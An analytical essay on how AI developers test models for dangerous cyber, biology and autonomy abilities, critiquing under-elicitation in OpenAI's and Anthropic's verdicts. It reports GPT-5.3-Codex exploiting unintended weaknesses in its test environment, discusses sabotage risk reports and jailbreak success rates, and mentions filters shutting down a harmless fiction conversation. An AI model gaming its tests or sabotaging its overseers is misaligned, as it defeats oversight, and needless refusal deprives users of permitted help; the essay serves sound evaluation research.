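XBOW sells a system of AI agents that look for security flaws by attacking websites with permission. In August 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5 below the High threshold. It reported that the model did about as well as o3 on CTF challenges and could not solve any of its simulated networks unaided. Eight days after the release, two XBOW employees described much stronger results. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, compared GPT-5 with the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models that their system had used before:

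| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's flaws found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps to a working attack | 24 | 17 |

They also tested the system on live websites listed on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to look for security flaws. With GPT-5, it broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

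The headline is misleading about what doubled. XBOW compared two sets of models inside the same system and did not report how GPT-5 performed on these tasks without it, so the results do not measure how much OpenAI under-elicited the model. They do suggest that OpenAI's tests failed to detect a real improvement, because XBOW had gained little from o3 but a lot from GPT-5, while OpenAI had found the two models about equal.

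XBOW used a model that OpenAI's verdict covered, and its agents automatically found and exploited flaws in real websites. That matches part of the High definition if website flaws matter enough in real operations, though OpenAI has since argued that they matter less than operating system flaws. XBOW's earlier combination of models could also break into live websites, but more slowly. If GPT-5 met the definition in this system, the earlier models may well have met it too.

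XBOW's staff put considerable work into the system. They designed tools suited to language models, gave agents different specialities, added a central coordinator and wrote software to check each reported attack. A beginner could not do this in a weekend, but OpenAI later described the attackers it worries about as groups that run sustained campaigns and often use custom infrastructure and tools. Such a group could plausibly build something similar, so under OpenAI's own standard for elicitation, it should test with a scaffold of this quality.

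By these standards, XBOW's results count against OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5 but are not enough to overturn it. XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its system gets more out of a model, and it chose which results to publish. De Moor and Ziegler also said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. They argued that the "aid" a model needs may be software instead of a person. Irregular, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, was less impressed, and in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* it called the model smarter than its predecessors but not yet a dependable offensive tool.

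### Misuse reports and the searches of 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The report shows that real attackers are able to make the effort, but it counts against the verdict on Opus 4 only if they used Opus 4 and the model did work that Anthropic had ruled out. If skilled operators did the difficult parts and used Claude to save time, the case would resemble Heelan's more than XBOW's.

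The large searches for software flaws in 2026 used newer models, so they can't show that a verdict from 2025 was wrong. Firefox's developers, quoted by Willison, wrote that most AI-generated reports of security flaws had been worthless only a few months earlier. They attributed the change to more capable models and to much better methods of steering them, running them in large numbers and filtering the results. They did not separate the two effects, both of which matter for elicitation. A developer that tests a model with year-old methods may reach a verdict that current methods would not support.

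XBOW also continued its tests. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.5, working without the source code as an outside attacker would, beat an earlier version that could read it. Being able to interact with the running software and prove that an attack worked mattered more than access to the code. Heelan had given o3 only code to read, so his experiment probably did not show the most that o3 could do. The newer models can also use far more tokens, which makes it harder to judge what an attacker could afford.

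Google DeepMind (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber specifically to improve its hacking ability. Tested without safety guardrails, it was significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. A verdict on an ordinary model may therefore not hold for a version that someone has trained further. For a model available only through the developer's own service, this matters mainly if someone steals it or the developer offers such training. DeepMind also compared its model with competitors, but could not measure the ability of versions newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused the tasks.

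### How OpenAI came to treat a model as High

OpenAI's tests changed so much during 2025 that its scores are hard to compare across the year. In July it replaced part of its CTF set with newer challenges and removed trivial ones. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. o3 had scored 59% on the professional challenges in April, but OpenAI found o3 and GPT-5 comparable when it gave both the same test.

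Much of the rise to 76% came from compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after its working memory fills up. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fill its memory up to ten times, and the model solved both of the simulated networks that o3 had failed to solve seven months earlier. Irregular tested the same model but didn't have enough time to experiment extensively with compaction, and found it no better than GPT-5. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one.

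Irregular's result supported OpenAI's verdict that the model was below High, but only weakly, because it missed an improvement that OpenAI had measured itself. OpenAI disclosed the problem, and its Safety Advisory Group recommended making sure that outside testers elicit enough from the models and asked for harder tests.

OpenAI's main argument for the verdict was that the model was not consistent enough. It had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack and making few mistakes. If High ability requires all three, a clear failure in one rules it out. OpenAI measured consistency by scoring single attempts at 34 challenges from CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was strong but still made too many mistakes for large-scale attacks.

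This is a better argument than any in the o3 card, but it overlooks that a criminal who attacks thousands of websites may not mind if many attempts fail, as long as nobody notices the failures. OpenAI also still did not state in the text what score would count as consistent.

In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. It nevertheless placed the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the threshold. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed all three of its tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, saying that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

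GPT-5.2-Codex, the last model below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first at High, scored similarly on two of the three tests. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, but it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on professional CTF challenges.

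The simulated networks showed a clearer improvement. OpenAI used 15 scenarios, four of them new, and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries:

| Model | 11 existing scenarios | 4 new scenarios | Pass rate given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | No results | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

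The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking (7 out of 15) makes the gap look larger than it was, because it counts the four scenarios without results as failures. The model passed 7 of the 11 scenarios with results, or 64%. On those 11, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so much of its lead came from the new scenarios.

GPT-5.3-Codex also got through two scenarios by exploiting unintended weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. After OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tested again, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. Exploiting the test environment would count as cheating in most tests, but in a hacking test, finding such weaknesses is close to the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI itself described the behaviour as realistic.

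Irregular's results did not show a clear line between the two ratings either. This time it used compaction, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and told it to continue if it stopped early. It also retested the two GPT-5.2 models:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
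| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had placed below High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software but used its own scaffold for comparison, so the scaffold may explain the difference. If it does, OpenAI may have underestimated GPT-5.2 Thinking. However, these challenges are much easier than a real operation, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the more realistic multi-stage scenarios in another Irregular test. The retest is a reason to doubt where OpenAI set the threshold for High, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 Thinking was dangerous.

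OpenAI was right to take the precaution because its remaining tests could no longer show a clear failure. The narrow margins suggest it could have taken it one or two models earlier. If XBOW's results meet the High definition, the precaution came about six months late.

### From High to Critical, and the other developers

The evidence for OpenAI's first Critical verdict was much more direct. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test set from 20 serious browser flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and developed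 working attacks on both.

Astra did what the threshold describes on real software, so OpenAI no longer had to infer much from prepared exercises. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few, but it would be odd to fault OpenAI for a cautious verdict on this evidence. Its timing in general is more open to criticism, because one of its earlier cyber tests had already reached an outside company's systems. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it. In November, OpenAI called the two GPT-6.2 models its most capable yet for cybersecurity, which did not surprise Mowshowitz.

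Anthropic was also restricting its models' cyber abilities by June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with cybersecurity filters. The company's Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview suggests why.

Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to warn that a model might reach the critical level within months. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also passed the alert threshold, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to technology companies' documents, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than its predecessor but still did not provide the "levels of uplift required" for the critical level. Google had done additional testing because of the earlier alert. But after three models in a row have passed the threshold, readers can no longer tell from the alert whether the critical level is close, and they cannot tell from the quoted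 verdict how much uplift that level requires.

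## Shortfalls that Anthropic reported in its own evaluations

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of its own testing rules. It released the list with a rewritten version of the policy. Anthropic said that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance. Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of the lapses themselves.

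### Three days late

In the original policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The three-month rule accounted for models becoming more capable through fine-tuning (further training) and better tools.

Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days late and said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation. The delay was trivial and the reason was good, since testing on time with a worse set-up would have been less informative.

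Anthropic responded to the lapse by extending the interval between full assessments from three months to six, a change much larger than the lapse itself. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a full assessment is due after six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, and should ideally end within about a month. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made teams run tests often instead of improving them. It used calendar time because it could not measure how much such improvements add to a model's ability.

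In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman accepted six months between full assessments for the time being, but thought this would be too long once models were closer to being dangerous. He would have preferred that Anthropic test the final model before each release, though he acknowledged that such tests delay releases and encourage companies to rush. He also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the assessment would start late. An Anthropic employee thought the policy already committed the company to six months. Stein-Perlman did not really expect Anthropic to exploit the gap, but he wanted a promise clear enough to compare with those of other companies.

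Under the new rule, Anthropic did not have to run a full round of tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. Anthropic explained in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* that the model had less than four times the effective compute of Opus 4 and had not accumulated six months of improvements. It still ran some automated tests voluntarily.

### Replaced autonomy tasks

Anthropic had listed five tasks in 2023 to test whether a model could act on its own. Each would take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. In another, it had to add a feature to a web framework. A model reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks, and one success in ten attempts at a task counted as a pass.

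Anthropic later replaced these tasks without amending the policy. It said the policy was ambiguous about whether replacing them required an amendment, and the text supports this. One passage defined the threshold by the tasks "listed" in an appendix, but the appendix described them as placeholders that would almost certainly change. Anthropic considered the new tasks a stronger test of the same level of ability.

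In the new policy, Anthropic described this level in words as the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks autonomously. Its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, would settle any unintended ambiguity, and the company would try to clarify the text in the next update. A critic from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, said the new policy was vaguer than the old one. Replacing a poor task with a better one is good practice, but a company that can change the tasks and the pass mark without notice could keep any model below the threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic did this.

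Stein-Perlman at first made a more serious accusation. He read the original policy to mean that a model that passed half the tasks had reached ASL-3, but in its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic treated the same score as only a warning. He wrote that he would call Anthropic's account a lie, except that the employees he had spoken to seemed genuinely not to understand the problem. Another reader compared the documents and found that the five tasks were only examples of a wider class. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, apologised and corrected it wherever he had made it publicly.

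The same reader also noticed that five tasks are too few. A model that could pass 60% of all tasks of this kind would pass fewer than three out of five about 32% of the time, and so would not trigger the warning. Counting one success in ten as a pass partly makes up for this.

### Missing elicitation techniques

The original policy required tests with "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques", because someone who stole the model could use such techniques too. Anthropic planned to spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt at an autonomy task and to have people check the transcripts for failures caused by a poor set-up. If Anthropic later found that a released model could pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers.

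In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best). It said that its internal report had disclosed these gaps and that it now tracked them systematically. It also wrote, "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

Stein-Perlman did not believe this last statement. He quoted Anthropic's May 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the company said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". The company's method of removing refusals might have damaged the model's abilities, and its prompts and scaffolds were probably far from optimal, especially for the CBRN tests. A member of Anthropic's stress-testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's evaluations, conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation,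 but wrote that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make it reach them. Stein-Perlman had already said he believed this too.

The two sides therefore agreed about the danger, and Stein-Perlman was right that the published sentence was wrong. The employee's version is better, but it depends on how far below the thresholds the scores were, and Anthropic's statement does not include the scores or the number of tests affected. Anthropic left the original sentence in place when it updated the page in May 2026.

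Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, also from May 2024, explained why the company could never guarantee full elicitation. Better prompts or further training might always bring out more, and there is no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. These are good reasons for missing an advanced technique, but not for leaving out chain-of-thought.

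The new policy was more specific. It required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with a realistic attacker's resources, and to test versions without safety training. At a minimum, Anthropic would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic tests its models at intervals, so a model that is safe at one test has to remain safe until the next. In 2023, Anthropic therefore aimed for its warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

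Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The warning test should then trigger at 100. A model with 99 units doesn't trigger the warning, so Anthropic continues to train it. The next test comes after a fourfold increase at most, when the model has no more than 396 units. The warning triggers while the model is still well below 600. Because the sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, Anthropic can continue training for a while as the testers work.

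Weak elicitation uses up the buffer. If the testers missed a technique that improves the model as much as doubling its compute, the model they measured at 99 units was really at 198 and would be at 792 by the next test, well past the danger point.

In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict how a model's abilities would grow, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew. Five months earlier, Anthropic had written that each new generation of models has "emergent capabilities", which make future models unusually hard to anticipate. Both statements can be true if average ability grows smoothly while particular skills appear suddenly, but the buffer was meant to protect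 against particular skills.

The new policy replaces the fixed buffer with a requirement that Anthropic show a model is unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques improve surprisingly quickly. Anthropic must also informally forecast how much test results will rise before the next round of testing. If it cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. The new policy more accurately describes what Anthropic was able to do, but it gives critics no specific number to check the company against.

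The forecast for Claude 3 Opus that Righetti cited in his criticism of OpenAI was of this kind. In May 2024, Anthropic's teams estimated that with three more months of work on elicitation and no additional pretraining (the main stage of training), the model had a 30% chance of reaching the warning level for autonomy, a 30% chance of reaching at least one of the warning levels for CBRN, and a 5% chance of reaching the one for cybersecurity. The chance of reaching at least one warning level was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how much the three possibilities overlapped.

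Anthropic called these warning levels "yellow lines" and the dangerous abilities themselves "red lines". The yellow-line tests were easier, so a model that failed them should also fail the red-line tests. If a model passed the yellow-line tests, Anthropic would have to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or had designed new tests to show that the model was still below the red line.

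A reader asked how high the forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated a yellow line as already crossed. An employee replied that it was reasonable to continue at almost any probability, because the yellow line lay below the red line, the red line had a sixfold buffer before real danger, and tying a pause to the forecast would give staff a reason to distort it. The employee also warned against treating the 30% forecast as precise, because some forecasters may have been thinking of future tests and others of existing ones.

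This is a good answer as long as both margins exist. But that October, Anthropic admitted that its tests in at least one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so part of the reassurance rested on rough predictions.

### What disclosure costs a company

Stein-Perlman took all his evidence of under-elicitation from Anthropic's own publications. A company that does not publish a review of its own compliance gives critics no such material. In May 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote in the discussion of Anthropic's reflections that openness has drawbacks, because staff have to spend time preparing internal documents for release and somebody may seize on a misreading. Stein-Perlman's mistaken charge about the autonomy tasks was such a misreading. Another reader had hinted that a secret policy was probably a bad one, but took most of that back and agreed that companies do not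 get enough credit for sharing good policies.

Anthropic seems to have attracted criticism that a more secretive company would have avoided. But the visible consequence of the four admissions was an argument on a web forum, which ended partly in Anthropic's favour. Readers who compare companies can reduce the disadvantage of disclosing shortfalls by asking every company the same questions, such as how often it tests and whether every test used chain-of-thought, and by recording unanswered questions as missing information rather than as evidence of no shortfalls.

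Anthropic had a much stronger incentive to stay silent about a dangerous model than about a test that was three days late. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund summarise Anthropic's own account of the problem. Under the old policy, a company that declared that a model had crossed a high threshold would have to take very burdensome measures or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. Admitting that a test was late had no such consequences.

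### Verdicts that rest on judgement

By 2026, Anthropic was reporting the more basic problem that it could follow its procedure and still not get a clear answer. The clearest case is its 10 February judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

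METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains where the subjectivity came from. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. They knew an entry-level researcher's daily work in more detail than any benchmark covers. But the group was small, and their employer stood to lose from a different answer. Their opinions of the model must also have depended on how well they had learned to use it, which is a form of elicitation that outsiders cannot rerun.

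In addition to using the survey, Anthropic promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic expected in practice to treat future models as ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, for autonomy. Anthropic (2025) had already published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, with reviews by its stress-testing team and METR, although the model was below the threshold and the policy did not require a report.

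These reports are a sensible response to uncertain elicitation. An argument that a model is unlikely to attempt sabotage, or that safeguards would catch it, can hold even if the model is more capable than its test scores indicate. But the argument still needs its own tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes one test of whether the model could choose the best frequency for harmful one-time actions. Anthropic conceded that it had under-elicited the model badly enough to weaken its confidence in the result, and it had no replacement for the test. Anthropic also gave "evaluation integrity under time pressure" its own heading in the conclusions of the Opus 4.6 card. Sixteen months earlier, it had lengthened its testing interval to avoid rushed elicitation.

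Two weeks after the verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the threshold. Anthropic wrote that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had passed them. Its main example was biology, where high scores on quick tests did not prove a model either safe or dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished.

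The new threshold for AI research is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to making the case that AI R&D-4 would have required. It only recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at the new threshold. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic abandoned the old threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached it. Williams and Freund still think it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. They welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, but note that these still rely largely on the company's own account.

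The change also makes elicitation harder to criticise. An outside tester can give a model an entry-level researcher's tasks and see how many it completes, but no single test can measure how fast AI is progressing. In April, after readers complained, Anthropic clarified that its definition referred to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers.

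Later verdicts also relied heavily on judgement. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the finding of low catastrophic risk as involving judgement calls, because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic argued that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that the risks therefore remained low given its safeguards. Comparing two models is often easier than measuring either against an absolute threshold, but the comparison can be no more reassuring than the judgement-based verdict on Mythos Preview.

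### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect. It published a discussion of the model's risks 42 days later, on 7 April, when it announced the model. The policy required such a discussion as soon as Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It also required one within 30 days of internal deployment if Anthropic determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

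Critics argued that the discussion was late because Anthropic had given some outside companies access weeks before the announcement. They have the better case, because Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment when it published the discussion, even though it was still offering the model only to selected organisations. The opposing view is that "public deployment" means any member of the public can use a model, so nothing was overdue because Mythos Preview had not been released that way even in April.

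The 30-day rule is harder to apply because the policy did not define a significant risk, and Anthropic had called one category of risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The critic who raised both complaints thought the delay hardly mattered for catastrophic risk, but worried that Anthropic could not reliably follow its own checklist. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for updates on the risks of individual models.

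## Developers' general defences

Critics usually attack a particular test, but developers often reply with arguments that would apply to any test. Developers argue that they took precautions anyway, that they considered more than the published scores, that the missing details are dangerous, or that better tests would cost too much. A reply answers the charge of under-elicitation if it shows that the model's true ability is close to its score, or that the verdict would hold even if the gap between them were large. A reply that only explains why the gap exists may excuse the developer, but readers still don't know what the model can do.

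### Precaution

In August 2025 OpenAI took what it called a "precautionary approach" and treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology without proof of danger, as it had done with ChatGPT agent a month earlier. Weak elicitation can mislead a developer only if it relies on a low score. If the developer assumes the model has the capability and builds the safeguards, a higher score from a better scaffold would not change which safeguards are required, at least up to the next threshold.

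This answer is complete for the threshold in question, and independent researchers have mostly accepted it. Epoch AI thought the precaution with Claude Opus 4 was largely justified. Stein-Perlman wrote in *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* that it seemed true that OpenAI's agent might be able to help novices.

OpenAI applies the same caution to refusals. On its tests for the High threshold, it reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the tacit knowledge test, below the threshold of 80%, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. The second score is the highest the model could have achieved if it had answered every question, so refusals can't make it too low. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might eventually show that Astra did not belong at High after all.

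The developer still has to rule out the next threshold, which raises the same problems. OpenAI assumed that Astra was High in biology but concluded that it was not Critical because it missed the thresholds on four prediction tests. OpenAI did check whether refusals had caused the low scores. They probably had not, since the helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the protein function test and the ordinary version scored 0.40. But OpenAI again described its results as a lower bound without saying how much higher Astra's true capability might be. It could not appeal to precaution in AI self-improvement, because it placed Astra below the High threshold there.

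Anthropic has also applied some of its precaution at the upper threshold, CB-2. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, but applied the same extra restrictions on dual-use biology research as it did for Mythos 5. That judgement therefore matters only to the extent that CB-2 would have required more than those restrictions.

OpenAI can no longer defend a release by ruling out a higher cybersecurity threshold, because its framework has no level above Critical. Its case for releasing Astra therefore rests on the safeguards.

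A developer can show that a model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them, as Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). By August 2025 four companies had moved to the second argument for biology. They then had to show that extremists could neither misuse the model through the company's own service nor steal it. Stein-Perlman judged their published evidence as follows:

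| Developer | Safeguards against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan, decent evidence that it works | Adequate if the company's claim is true, but the claim leaves out many insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan, decent evidence, though less than Anthropic's | Nothing substantive published |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Credible claim, but to a level he thought too low |
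| xAI | Mentions "filters" without describing them | Very implausible claim with no justification |

Precaution therefore replaced one badly explained verdict with another at two of the four companies, and on security the explanations were poor almost everywhere.

Tests of safeguards also have an elicitation problem. A weak attack makes a safeguard look strong, just as a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability makes the model look safe. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. The 91.5% figure excludes OpenAI's filters and monitoring, which would have to stop whatever the model didn't refuse. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it also tested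 Astra against attackers who could adapt, and counted a defence as successful only if it held through every attempt.

Precaution also has drawbacks. A user of Claude Opus described how the model's filters shut down a conversation about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered catgirls. Anthropic described a more serious drawback in February 2026. It had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but a company that says only that it cannot rule out a danger has a weak case for action.

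### Overall judgement

Under OpenAI's framework, a verdict reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how robust the tests were. This is a good principle because it lets staff discount a low score if they know the scaffold kept crashing, which a rule based only on the score would not allow. Expert probing, in which specialists try to get useful work out of a model, can also avoid some of the faults of automated tests. An expert who gets a poor answer can rephrase the question or point out the mistake, which is a form of elicitation.

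Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 shows how much of such a judgement a company can publish. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, and Anthropic published the scale and the individual ratings. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any model at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. These ratings are relevant evidence because CB-2 is about replacing such specialists, but the disagreement among the three chemists suggests that the result depends heavily on which experts a company asks.

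The card also contains a result that fits the verdict less well. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, but thought specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details. The specialists were not necessarily world leaders, and the task was defensive, so the exercise doesn't show that the model reached CB-2. Because Anthropic published the result, readers can at least weigh it against the verdict.

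Expert probing can also under-elicit a model. Anthropic's experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version, and the company noted that some of the flaws they found, such as poor calibration and a lack of new ideas, might be more pronounced in that version. Anthropic cited the same kinds of flaw as reasons why the model fell short of CB-2, so that finding may partly reflect the version tested.

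An independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably did not reach CB-2. But the reviewers thought the verdict depended too much on a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten. They asked Anthropic to let a third party examine the unpublished evidence, put follow-up questions to the company and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

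Other outsiders have had to decide how much to trust evidence they can't see. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the commentator nostalgebraist partly trusted Anthropic's references to everything it had learned while working with a model. But nostalgebraist found it discouraging that, after 120 pages of statistics and methods, the best defence of the card's conclusions was that Anthropic might have had other reasons for them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepted the argument that Opus 5 stayed below certain thresholds because a Mythos model of about the same capability had stayed below them. He objected that the autonomy tests were saturated and that "they're going on vibes".

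Developers can answer the charge of under-elicitation with their overall judgement, because their staff may know that a model failed for reasons no scaffold would fix. Readers can check the number of experts, the rating scale and the level of disagreement if the company publishes them. For staff impressions and trends across unreleased checkpoints, they have to rely on an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence.

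### Secrecy

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, defended secrecy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Speaking for himself, he said that much of the information about weapons tests is hazardous and that many outside evaluators probably can't protect it as well as Google can, so a promise to share everything with them could backfire. He also thought that companies might have good reason to keep advances in training methods from spreading.

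This is persuasive for some details and irrelevant to others:

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | Example of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous biology, with answers | Plausibly; publication can also spoil the test, because models may train on it | |
| Grading rubric for a weapons plan | Plausibly, since it may list the correct steps | |
| Code for a strong hacking scaffold | Plausibly, since an attacker could use it | |
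| General scale for rating a model's help | Hardly | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 |
| Lowest and highest possible score | Hardly | Anthropic, expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 |
| Number of attempts or token budget | Hardly | Anthropic, one million tokens for an RNA design task |
| Tools allowed | Hardly | OpenAI, Python and web search for a test on viral shells |
| Warning score and how the company chose it | Hardly | OpenAI, thresholds informed by 14 outside experts |

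The companies' reports are the best evidence that much of the secrecy is unnecessary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out. If one company can safely publish a kind of detail, its rivals need a specific reason for withholding it. All three reports were weak on examples of test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The need for secrecy could plausibly excuse the lack of examples, but it mostly doesn't excuse the lack of detail about elicitation.

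Questions about harmless laboratory work are an intermediate case. A company could publish a few and keep the rest private, which would let readers judge the test's difficulty without spoiling it. Righetti wanted sample questions from OpenAI's tacit knowledge test for this reason.

Where secrecy is justified, it excuses a company for not showing its evidence, but it gives no reason to think that the elicitation was good.

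### Cost and danger of fuller tests

Companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can, so tests done before release have to be quick. Shah told 80,000 Hours, more frankly than most companies do in their statements, that his team tries to make its tests as good as possible and can sometimes get more time, but would probably do better without the time limit. Heidecke described the same pressure more favourably, saying that OpenAI balances speed and thoroughness.

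Shah concluded that companies should rely less on tests tied to a release. He argued that AI progress is fairly continuous, so a company can test the previous model, or test a month before launch, as long as its warning threshold leaves a safety buffer. Testers would then have time to do the work properly. He made an exception for a model's inclination to cause harm, which small changes in training can alter considerably.

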